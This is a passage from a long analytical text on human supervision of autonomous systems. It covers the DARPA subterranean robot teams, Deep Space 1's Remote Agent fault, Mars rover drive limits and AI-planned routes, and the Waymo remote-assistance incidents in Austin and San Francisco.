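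Although the team emphasized autonomy, its supervisor spent 18 of the 60 minutes driving robots by joystick. Eight of the team's 18 points came from areas that robots entered this way. Four minutes in a narrow cave passage led to two points, and ten minutes in a foggy tunnel led to six. The robots needed the supervisor in the tunnel because their software could not plan a path through fog. Other interventions achieved less. An attempt to drive a robot down some stairs failed because the connection kept dropping, and two short interventions to keep robots on the course were probably unnecessary.

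A supervisor who is driving one robot has less attention for the others. This is partly why MARBLE limited itself to four robots. Its supervisor could spend ten minutes driving one of them in the fog only because the others could work alone.

The CERBERUS supervisor worked more like a dispatcher. He assigned each walking robot an area, decided how long it could stay out of contact and gave it a new task when it returned. He spent most of his time judging reports. The team preferred short trips because he could redirect the robots more often, though it acknowledged that this gave him more work.

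His workload became a problem when one robot sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The team had set the robot's alarm at half the gas concentration that DARPA specified, hoping to detect leaks from farther away and relying on the supervisor to sort out the results. The reports queued in order of arrival while he was also controlling other robots, and he scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. A robot can easily send a doubtful report, but the threshold for sending one should account for the time a person needs to judge it.

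Switching between robots also took time, because the supervisor had to request the newly selected robot's map or sensor data and wait, sometimes for several seconds, before choosing its next task. He was so busy that he placed only three of the eight radio relays his robots carried, although more relays might have kept the robots in contact. The team had already replaced the several computers it used in earlier rounds with one computer and two main windows, and it concluded that a single window would have been even better.

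CoSTAR tried to help the supervisor with a software assistant called Copilot. *NeBula* (2021) explains that Copilot treated the supervisor as a member of the robot team and scheduled tasks for the whole team, taking the person's mental workload into account, so the supervisor no longer had to remember long sequences of tasks. But *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) reports that when the team connected Copilot to several real robots, its approach did not scale well as they added more. CSIRO Data61 used a more flexible division of labor. Its operator could drive a single robot or let the robots divide the exploration among themselves, according to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021).

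The final scores are poor evidence about which role works best, because each team had one scored run in the final round and the teams also differed in their robots, sensors and luck. CERBERUS scored with 51% of its reports and MARBLE with 53%, so the two roles made little visible difference to accuracy.

### Errors that nobody scores

MARBLE scored four of its 18 objects only after at least one failed report. Without DARPA's replies, the supervisor might have accepted the first report for each and left the objects recorded in the wrong place. A supervisor could also learn from the replies during the run which kinds of report to trust. In a real mine, nobody would know whether a report was right until someone went to look.

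Supervisors in the contest also knew there were 40 objects to find, so they could always tell that some were still missing. Rescuers may not know how many people are trapped. If no new reports appear on the screen, the robots could have found everyone or missed someone.

Even in the contest, the replies covered only what the supervisor reported, so MARBLE got no warning about the vent message it had overlooked. The team could work out what it had missed only because DARPA released the true positions afterward.

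The scoring was also a poor guide to how cautious a rescue team should be. Finding a survivor earned no more points than finding a rope, and a false report used up only one of 45 allowed reports. In a rescue, overlooking a survivor could be fatal, and a false report could send people into an unstable tunnel for nothing. The contest was also too strict about location. One gas report failed because it was 5.4 meters from the source, and every misplaced report was within about 20 meters of its object, which might be close enough for a rescuer to find it.

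A report could also earn a point even if the software had misidentified the object. In the vent report that MARBLE's supervisor overlooked, the software had mistaken a bucket for a vent, but a real vent happened to be above it, so DARPA would have awarded a point if the supervisor had sent the report. That point could have encouraged the supervisor to trust the robots' other vent reports, even though the software correctly detected no vents in the final and mistook many white walls for vents.

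## Confirming state and plans by telemetry: Deep Space 1 and the Mars rovers

Unlike someone supervising robots in a cave, spacecraft controllers usually know when to expect telemetry, the measurements and messages that a spacecraft sends to Earth. They can write down beforehand what it should contain, and they then compare that prediction with what arrives.

In May 1999, a team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and Ames Research Center supervised a program called Remote Agent in this way. The program planned and carried out operations aboard Deep Space 1, a probe nearly 76 million miles from Earth. A radio signal took more than 13 minutes to get there and back.

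### Planner, executive and diagnosis

Controllers normally send a probe a timed list of commands. For Remote Agent, they set goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and the program worked out the commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts.

The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. To help determine the probe's position, for example, it queried the navigation software for asteroids to photograph, then scheduled the pictures and the turns needed to point the camera at each asteroid. The executive broke each task into commands, sent them one at a time and checked that each had the intended effect.

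The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It tracked the executive's commands and compared the sensor readings with a model of how each component behaves, keeping only explanations that fitted all the readings. If a sensor showed that the camera's switch was off while the camera was still sending pictures, a broken sensor would explain both facts, since the camera could not send pictures with its switch off. The same reasoning can establish the condition of a part that no sensor measures directly.

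For a minor fault, the executive applied a repair that Livingstone suggested. For a serious one, it put the probe into a safe idle state and asked the planner for a new plan. If that was not enough, the program waited for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. Controllers could also disable Remote Agent with a single command, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999).

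### A prediction that was wrong

Remote Agent chose its own timing, and controllers could not know exactly when it would act, so the team prepared a file of predicted events, partly to ensure that the right specialists would be at their desks. The team also ran an identical copy of the planner on the ground. On the probe, Remote Agent reported each significant event and sent regular "heartbeat" messages to show that its parts were still running.

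The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17, and the first mismatch came soon afterward. The planner was searching for a plan along a different path than in the previous day's ground test. Conditions were supposed to be practically identical, and the team saw no reason for the difference.

The plan was correct. The team later found that the probe and the ground computer had different versions of a file listing asteroid targets, so the two planners had solved slightly different problems. A mismatch means that something differs from what people assumed, but the mistake may be in the prediction. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomous spacecraft.

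The controllers had also arranged a simulated fault, in which the camera appeared to be stuck on. Rayman (1999), Deep Space 1's chief mission engineer, writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off and then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power it would use.

### The engine that kept running

At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, it became clear that Remote Agent had not sent the expected command to shut down the ion engine. An ion engine normally runs for hours at a time, so a controller who did not know when it was due to stop would have seen nothing odd.

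The telemetry quickly narrowed down the cause. The table lists the explanations that Bernard and colleagues mention, along with the signs each would be expected to produce given the program's design.

| Possible explanation | Expected sign | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program had crashed | No more heartbeats | The program was still running |
| The executive had abandoned the plan | An abort and a request for a new plan | No abort |
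| One command had failed to go out | Later steps continue | The plan had stopped moving |
| The executive had stopped in some unforeseen way | A running program that makes no progress | A match |

The last row resembles the "all other problems" branch that students underrated in the car experiments. The Deep Space 1 team had to take this possibility seriously because they had evidence against each of the named causes.

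The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger, so the team had time to investigate. The team requested information about Remote Agent's internal state before sending any commands that might change it. Rayman calls this fortunate, because some of the answers contained clues to the fault. Late that afternoon, the team stopped the experiment. Remote Agent had issued a back-up command when it started the engine, and that command shut the engine down.

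By then the team had found the fault, a timing error between two processes in the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the error in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One process checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. If none had, it went to sleep until the next signal woke it. During the flight, a signal arrived after the check but before the process went to sleep, so the process missed it. The other process would not send another signal until it got a reply, so each waited for the other indefinitely.

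The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). Ordinary tests reveal such a fault only if the signal arrives at the wrong instant. A model checker works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. Havelund's group had used one in 1997 to find the same type of error elsewhere in the executive, but the programmers wrote the faulty section after that check. After the halt in 1999, some of the group searched the executive's code without being told where the error was. They began on Friday afternoon and had found it by Sunday morning.

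A developer quoted in JPL's announcement gave Remote Agent much of the credit for the diagnosis because it had provided "a list of possible reasons for the bug." Bernard and colleagues give more credit to the telemetry, which let people on the ground follow every message between the program's parts. Their explanation is more useful to a supervisor, since an agent that is malfunctioning may also explain the fault poorly.

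### Flying again with the fault still aboard

Remote Agent had met about 70% of its test objectives. In about 10 hours overnight, the team designed a six-hour experiment to cover the rest and tested it together with a patch for the timing error. On Wednesday, Deep Space 1's managers accepted the experiment but declined to send the patch because the team had not tested it enough.

They thought the fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours, given how rarely it had appeared on the ground. If it did recur, a contingency procedure would still let the team meet most of the remaining objectives.

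Havelund and colleagues point out that the timing of such processes is highly sensitive to the surrounding hardware and software, so thousands of successful ground tests may reveal little about the probe. The fault had appeared in space on the first attempt, within a day.

But the decision did not need a precise estimate of the chance of success. Suppose that finishing the experiment was worth 3 and that another halt would have meant a loss of 1 in wasted work. The run was then worth attempting if its chance of success was above 1/(3 + 1), or 25%, so a 50% chance would have been enough. The loss was small because the probe could coast safely and the controllers could switch the program off. A patch might have removed the known fault, but it might also have introduced an unknown one, and nobody could estimate the loss from that.

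In the second run, on Friday, May 21, Remote Agent handled three simulated failures, including a broken sensor that it correctly distinguished from a fault in the device being measured. The timing error did not recur, but according to Rayman, supporting software apparently failed to deliver confirmation that one of the engine's start-up commands had worked. The engine had behaved correctly, but without the confirmation, Remote Agent left it off and went on with the rest of the plan.

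So the program was wrong about the engine's state, but what it did was safe and lost only a period of thrust that the test no longer needed. Bernard and colleagues note that resending the readings periodically would have avoided the problem, and MARBLE's robots re-sent their reports this way. The ground displays had the same weakness, since each message depended on earlier ones. One display could not handle missing messages and showed the plan's progress incorrectly.

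### A planning day for a Mars rover

Remote Agent ran for 35 hours in all, whereas Mars rover teams have for years had to confirm states and plans routinely. Mars is on average 225 million kilometers from Earth, so a signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way, which is too long for anyone to steer a rover by joystick.

Drive planners for the Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, start with its latest images and status data and with orbital images. They mark a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. They can also draw keep-out zones around dangerous ground and choose how much autonomy to give the rover. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) lists the driving modes. In the main autonomous mode, the rover maps the ground ahead and steers around hazards. In a guarded mode, it stops when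 it detects a hazard, and in an unguarded mode, it follows the commanded path without assessing the terrain.

The planners then run the commands through a simulation, which the mission uses every day, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The simulation can show whether the commands work with the rover's software and where they should take it, but not whether the ground is as firm as it looks. In autumn 2024, the team sent Perseverance up a slope that looked easy in images, but the soil was so loose that many drives stopped early.

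The rover therefore carries limits with it, and each kind of stop gives the planners different information.

| What ends the drive | What the planners can infer |
|---|---|
| The allotted time runs out | The drive went as intended, since they expect every long autonomous drive to end this way |
| The rover finds no safe path | It probably met an obstacle that they had not known about |
| The wheels slip more than the limit allows | The ground is looser or steeper than they assumed |
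| The cameras cannot track the rover's movement | Its position is uncertain |
| A wheel motor draws too much current for too long | A wheel may be pushing against a rock |

The engineers call all of these "faults," which makes the first two sound worse than they are, so a new supervisor might spend a morning investigating a successful drive.

The check for slip uses two measurements with different weaknesses. Counting wheel turns gives the distance the rover should have traveled, and comparing successive pictures of the ground gives the distance it did travel. At a sandy site called Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so wheels that turned far enough for 10 meters moved the rover less than 60 centimeters. A wheel count alone would have given the wrong position for the rover. The scientists gave up on the site and chose other targets.

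When a limit stops a drive, the rover stays where it is until people send a new plan. Waiting is usually safe, but the rover may already be stuck. Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. Slip limits are meant to stop a rover while it can still reverse.

### Comparing the result with the plan

After a drive, the planners compare where the rover went and why it stopped with what they had intended. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from late 2024 in which this comparison led to a change in the limits. Perseverance had to cross 75 meters of ground so featureless that its cameras could not track its movement, and two drives ended in faults.

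For the third drive, the planners turned off the usual protection and required only one successful position check every 20 meters. They did so because the design specifications indicated that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward, and because the earlier drives had shown that the ground was firm. The tracking kept failing for the first 26 meters, then recovered as the ground became more varied.

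The rover team was slower to act when the possible damage was permanent. Perseverance's brakes had begun to close before its motors had slowed enough, and engineers allow each motor only five such events in its lifetime. One steering motor had three in 156 Martian days. The team halted driving, found the cause and changed nine software settings. Maimone and colleagues report that updates made to solve this problem later caused faults in the steering motors on harmless ground. The managers of Deep Space 1 had worried about this kind of surprise when they rejected the patch.

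In 2026, Perseverance also began to confirm its own position by matching pictures of its surroundings to a map made from orbit. The processor it uses for this has developed memory faults, so the software accepts a position only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimeters. On February 2, the first run failed a memory check and the next two gave identical positions.

Repeating a calculation helps here, although having the cold-store robot reread its latch switch did not. The memory errors occur largely at random, so two runs are unlikely to contain the same one. But both runs use the same map and pictures, so their agreement would not reveal a mistake in the map or the pictures.

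### Routes planned by a generative AI model

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 meters along routes planned with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. The model examined slope data and high-resolution images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic, Claude built the path from ten-meter segments and revised it after critiquing its own work.

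JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. JPL says they did this to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's software. Commands can pass this check even if the simulation models the sand in front of the rover poorly.

Anthropic reports that the engineers made only minor changes. In one case, images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. JPL gives a slightly different account, in which the model used the same imagery and data as human planners. If Anthropic is right about the missing images, the drivers had information that the agent lacked, as did the participants in the plan A and plan B experiment.

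The rover also used its own cameras to help it navigate between waypoints. During the second drive, which took two and a half hours, it evaluated several possible paths as it drove. NASA later published an orbital image showing the AI-planned route and the one the rover took, so anyone can compare the two.

Two successful drives are encouraging but cannot rule out fairly frequent mistakes. If one such route in ten led to trouble, two in a row would still succeed 81% of the time. The drives also don't show how good the route would have been without the drivers' changes. The case for sending the plans rested more on the checks before the drive and the limits during it than on Claude's record as a planner, because Claude had no such record on Mars.

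Anthropic says the engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time. Planners would save less if they had to examine every AI route as closely as the first two. Skipping the comparison with ground-level images would save more time, but it would remove the check that led to the one change Anthropic describes.

### What this costs, and what is cheap

All this makes exploration slow. Perseverance's longest drive in a day, 411.7 meters on June 19, 2025, took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). A person could walk that far in five minutes. By October 11, 2026, its 2,006th Martian day, the rover had covered 45.22 kilometers, according to NASA's *Perseverance Rover Updates* (2026), an average of about 23 meters per Martian day, including the many days it spent drilling or examining rocks. On Deep Space 1, a second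 run began three days after the halt and lasted six hours.

Some of the delay is avoidable, though the part caused by distance would remain however much people trusted the software. People used to fix the start time of each rover activity in advance, so the rover sat idle when it finished one early. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that since October 5, 2023, software on the rover has adjusted the schedule to how long each activity actually takes, which has cut idle time significantly. Planning aboard the spacecraft, which made Deep Space 1's controllers uneasy in 1999, is now part of routine work on Mars.

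Few other organizations could afford to work like this. Remote Agent cost about $8 million to develop, and Perseverance's robotics team has had as many as 60 engineers. Some operations also can't safely pause while people decide what to do. A Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and a car that stops in traffic may create a new danger.

The detailed simulators, large staff and long waits take a lot of money or time. Several of the other practices need little more than forethought. A supervisor can write down what should happen next and when, and ask questions before restarting an agent that has stopped. A programmer can make the agent send a heartbeat, repeat its full state at intervals, and schedule a stop command whenever it starts something that could run on too long. A scheduled stop command of this kind shut down Deep Space 1's engine.

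The supervisor of the cold store could use a thermometer to check that the door is shut. Before the robot shuts it at eleven, she writes down that the room should be back at its normal temperature by 11:20. Suppose this happens on 90% of the nights when the door is shut and 10% of the nights when it is open, regardless of what the latch switch reports. Over 1,000 nights, the temperature would match her prediction after 684 of the 760 true "door closed" messages and eight of the 80 false ones. The robot has to wait 20 minutes for the check, but a matching reading raises the probability that the door is shut from 0.905 to about 0.99, well above the threshold of 0.9.

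## Answering a driverless car's question: Waymo's remote assistance

A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane can't wait a day for a new plan, as a stopped Mars rover usually can, because other vehicles need to get past. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, therefore has people at screens who answer questions from its cars, a service it calls remote assistance.

### How a car gets an answer

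Waymo's *Fleet response* gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car sends a remote assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car's software perceives, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the question. In harder cases the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The software considers the answer and decides what to do.

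As with the drones searching the river, the pictures are a partly independent check on the software. An attentive assistant may notice a flashing light in them that is missing from the drawing, but if a truck blocks the cameras' view of the light, the assistant can't see it either.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a similar arrangement. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, that a truck acts on a suggestion only when it can do so safely and, if nobody answers, makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply to Markey adds that its assistants do not watch over particular cars. They answer one request, then return to a pool to wait for another. The car keeps trying to resolve the situation while it waits, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before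 anyone answers.

An assistant therefore sees a situation only if the software sends a request about it, and will not notice a mistake the software makes without sending one. Waymo says its cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, which may catch a few mistakes that the software has not detected.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, or for fewer if some cars are parked. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines.

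A US-based team handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Waymo reports a median one-way delay between car and assistant of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. These figures cover only signal travel time. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from request to answer, including the time an assistant needs to look and respond, is "a matter of seconds."

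At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 4 meters in 250 milliseconds but 78 meters in five seconds. An assistant is therefore far too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo leaves that entirely to the software. If the car has already stopped, a quarter of a second hardly matters compared with whether an assistant is free and gives the right answer.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a wrong answer to a driverless car's question. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on a bus's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals.

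An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

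The NTSB had not determined that human error led to the illegal passing, despite the headline in the trade magazine *School Bus Fleet*, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB's account establishes that the assistant gave a wrong answer and the car then moved, but not why the assistant answered "No" or whether the car would have stayed put without an answer. The board is still working on the probable cause and warns that the information in its account may change.

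### What "No" could mean

The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" is correct if either condition fails, so the answer did not show which one the assistant was denying. An assistant who recognized the bus but overlooked the lights would give the same answer as one looking at a different vehicle. Separate questions would have made the first mistake easier to catch, because a "yes" to "is this a school bus?" would have left the software with only the lights to check.

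The prompt is also worded as a question about the bus, although the answer affects what the car does. The assistant may not have known that "No" would send the car past the bus. If so, the assistant could have answered wrongly about the bus's state without considering whether the car should pass it. Wording the prompt as "May I pass this bus?" would have made the consequence clear.

Waymo has not disclosed whether the assistant could answer "unsure." If the screen offered only "Yes" and "No," an assistant who was unsure had to pick one or leave the car waiting. An "unsure" button would help only if the car then stayed where it was or passed the question to someone else.

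It is also unclear which pictures the assistant saw and for how long. Waymo's tools normally include live video and a rewind function, but a passing car may have blocked the view of the bus. Four drivers had gone past before the assistant answered, which could have made the bus look as if it had finished loading. That would have been weak evidence, because drivers who had missed the signals or followed the car in front would also have gone past.

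Seeing a car stand still may push people to intervene. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to monitor three to nine simulated driverless cars and call for help if one was stuck. The longer a car stood still, the more often they called for help, whether or not it was needed. They also relied heavily on the car's own messages, intervening 92% of the time when a car asked for help and holding off 94% of the time when it did not.

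The Austin prompt, at least as the NTSB quotes it, contained no suggested answer. But an assistant who wanted to get the stopped car moving would have had a reason to answer "No." Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, though it also immediately decertifies anyone who makes a mistake until they have had more training. No public evidence shows that time pressure or habitual responses to repeated prompts played a part in Austin.

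### Why the car's own evidence did not prevail

The car had stopped for the bus, so its software presumably had some evidence that the signals were active. Waymo has not published how the software weighs such evidence against an assistant's answer. An example with invented numbers shows how much this weighing matters.

Suppose the software assigns a 90% probability to the signals being active, and assistants give the wrong answer once in 100 requests. Out of 1,000 such stops, the signals are active at 900 and inactive at 100. Assistants wrongly answer "No" at nine of the 900 and correctly answer "No" at 99 of the 100. The probability that the signals are inactive after a "No" is 99/108, or about 0.92.

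If passing a loading bus does 99 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, the action threshold is 0.99 and the car should stay where it is. A single "No" would justify moving only if assistants made fewer than about one mistake in 900. Asking a second assistant would take only a few more seconds, and another "No" would raise the probability that the bus is not loading to 0.999, provided that the two assistants were not both misled by the same poor view.

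Waymo says its cars can reject advice, and its letter gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The software had good evidence for delaying because it could see the cyclist. In Austin, the car asked the assistant about the fact its decision depended on. If a car treats the assistant as the authority on that fact, it has little reason to overrule the answer, so its ability to reject advice may not help when the assistant misreads a bus.

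### A recall that did not end the problem

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before this. By early December 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes the fault to an August 2025 software release. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17.

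The recall report attributes these failures to a bad prediction by the software and does not mention remote answers. In the January incident, a remote answer came just before the car moved. Correcting the prediction alone would not protect a car from a wrong answer, so the January incident may need a different fix.

Reports of cars passing buses continued, including one on March 25, 2026, according to Audacy. NHTSA then opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. It is numbered RQ26006 and opened on November 6, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also investigate what caused those later violations, which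 may show how often a remote answer was involved.

Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March. That record is encouraging, but it includes a summer when most schools were closed, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

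### The San Francisco power cut

Three weeks before the Austin assistant gave a wrong answer, many cars in San Francisco waited too long for any answer. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a remote assistant's confirmation that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and some cars waited in the street and added to the congestion.

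City supervisors held a hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and just over 800 of its cars had entered it. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars.

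People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to the authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to hotline calls.

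### How one cause fills a queue

Waymo plans its staffing using records of requests by city and time of day, along with forecasts of trips and mileage. This works well as long as requests have unrelated causes. Suppose a company has 300 cars in a city and five assistants, who take an average of 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer ten requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, so five arrive per minute. If the requests are independent, about 87% of them reach an assistant immediately and the average wait is under two seconds.

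Now the power fails in a district where 120 of the cars are driving. Each of these cars sends a request about a dark traffic signal after every four minutes of driving, so at first they send 30 requests a minute. The other 180 cars still send three. The assistants can answer only ten a minute, so the queue grows by 23 cars a minute.

The queue eventually levels off, but only because a waiting car does not reach another signal. It settles when each request takes 12 minutes:

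120/(4 + 12) + 180/(60 + 12) = 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 requests a minute

By then, 90 of the 120 cars in the district without power are standing still, as are 30 cars elsewhere in the city with questions unrelated to the power cut.

Doubling the staff to ten would cut the wait to three minutes and leave 60 cars standing. The company would need about 15 assistants, three times its usual number, to keep up. But all the cars in the district are requesting help because of the same power outage. If one person could send them all a message that the power was out, and they could then cross without requesting help, the extra requests would disappear.

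Waymo can move work to another center if one fails, but a surge in requests affects every center because they share one pool. Zoox, a rival, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer taxis available if necessary. A company that did this early enough could keep the queue short, but it would have to turn passengers away.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some cars were blocking other Waymos, so an assistant might have needed to free a particular car before answering the next one would help. In a first-come, first-served queue, a car blocking a fire engine also has to wait behind earlier requests from cars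 that are in nobody's way. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage.

### When waiting does more harm than going

Waymo set up the confirmation checks early on, when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively." A Waymo manager told the hearing that cars in a widespread outage no longer need to contact an assistant at dark signals.

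Whether a car should ask for help at a dark traffic signal depends on how long it would wait for an answer. Suppose a car crossing unaided makes a serious mistake once in 200 crossings, each mistake causes 100 units of harm, and an assistant would always prevent it. Asking then prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm per crossing. If a car standing in the intersection causes 0.01 units of harm per second, it should ask when it can expect an answer within 50 seconds. A 12-minute wait would cause 7.2 units of harm, more than 14 times the average harm that asking prevents.

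A fixed rule to always ask or never ask will therefore sometimes be wrong. If the car received the length of the queue, it could ask on a quiet evening and proceed by itself during a citywide outage. The new policy is reasonable for the kind of event that prompted it, but it removes a human check at intersections where a police officer may be directing traffic.

Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 signals successfully, but it has not published how many crossed without help. Even 7,000 unaided crossings with no crash would be compatible with a crash rate as high as about one in 2,300, so some doubt would remain about the safety of a fleet that makes thousands of crossings in a single outage.

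Smith raises the more basic question of what a car does while it waits. A slow answer is an inconvenience if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place to stop, but a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, as Waymo's appeared to, depends on a prompt answer far more than "fully autonomous" implies. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog, but the cars waited in the intersection because of how Waymo had designed them.

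Cars can get stuck together for reasons other than dark signals. On July 4, 2026, a line of Waymos in San Francisco sat behind a disabled one when they could have driven around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion.

### What Markey asked and what the companies answered

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and his office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to disclose how often assistants help their cars. Only Waymo uses assistants overseas, and only Waymo has a substantial share without a US driver's license. Signal delays vary widely. All the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this.

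| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

*A dash means that Markey's report gives no figure.*

The report describes these delays as a concern because research suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. This applies most directly to Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, and much less to someone answering a question for a parked car. Waymo's assistants cannot steer, although a specially trained assistant could use a company tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

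In the report, Markey also asks whether the assistant in the Austin case lacked a US license or had a slow connection. The assistant was in Michigan, so neither of Waymo's overseas arrangements can explain the answer. Markey's other question, why the car followed the advice, is harder to dismiss. Zoox assured him that its taxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality." A car can reject such guidance only when its sensors give it a better view than the assistant has.

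Waymo refuses to disclose the number of requests, arguing in part that the raw figure would be misleading because most requests need no answer. May Mobility says that companies count sessions differently. These are fair objections to comparing raw totals, but they do not apply to the number of answers that cars acted on and the share that proved wrong. Outsiders could judge the risk far better from those two figures than from signal delays.

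Waymo's other reason is that the data are trade secrets. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company gave the same reason in January for withholding details of the San Francisco stoppages from a state regulator. The total number of stoppages was public by March.

### The safety record and its critics

Waymo's best argument is its crash record. Waymo reports that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. According to NPR, analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The record also covers remote assistance indirectly, because it would include any serious crash that a remote assistant's wrong answer led to. If wrong answers were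 both common and very dangerous, the serious crash rate should be higher.

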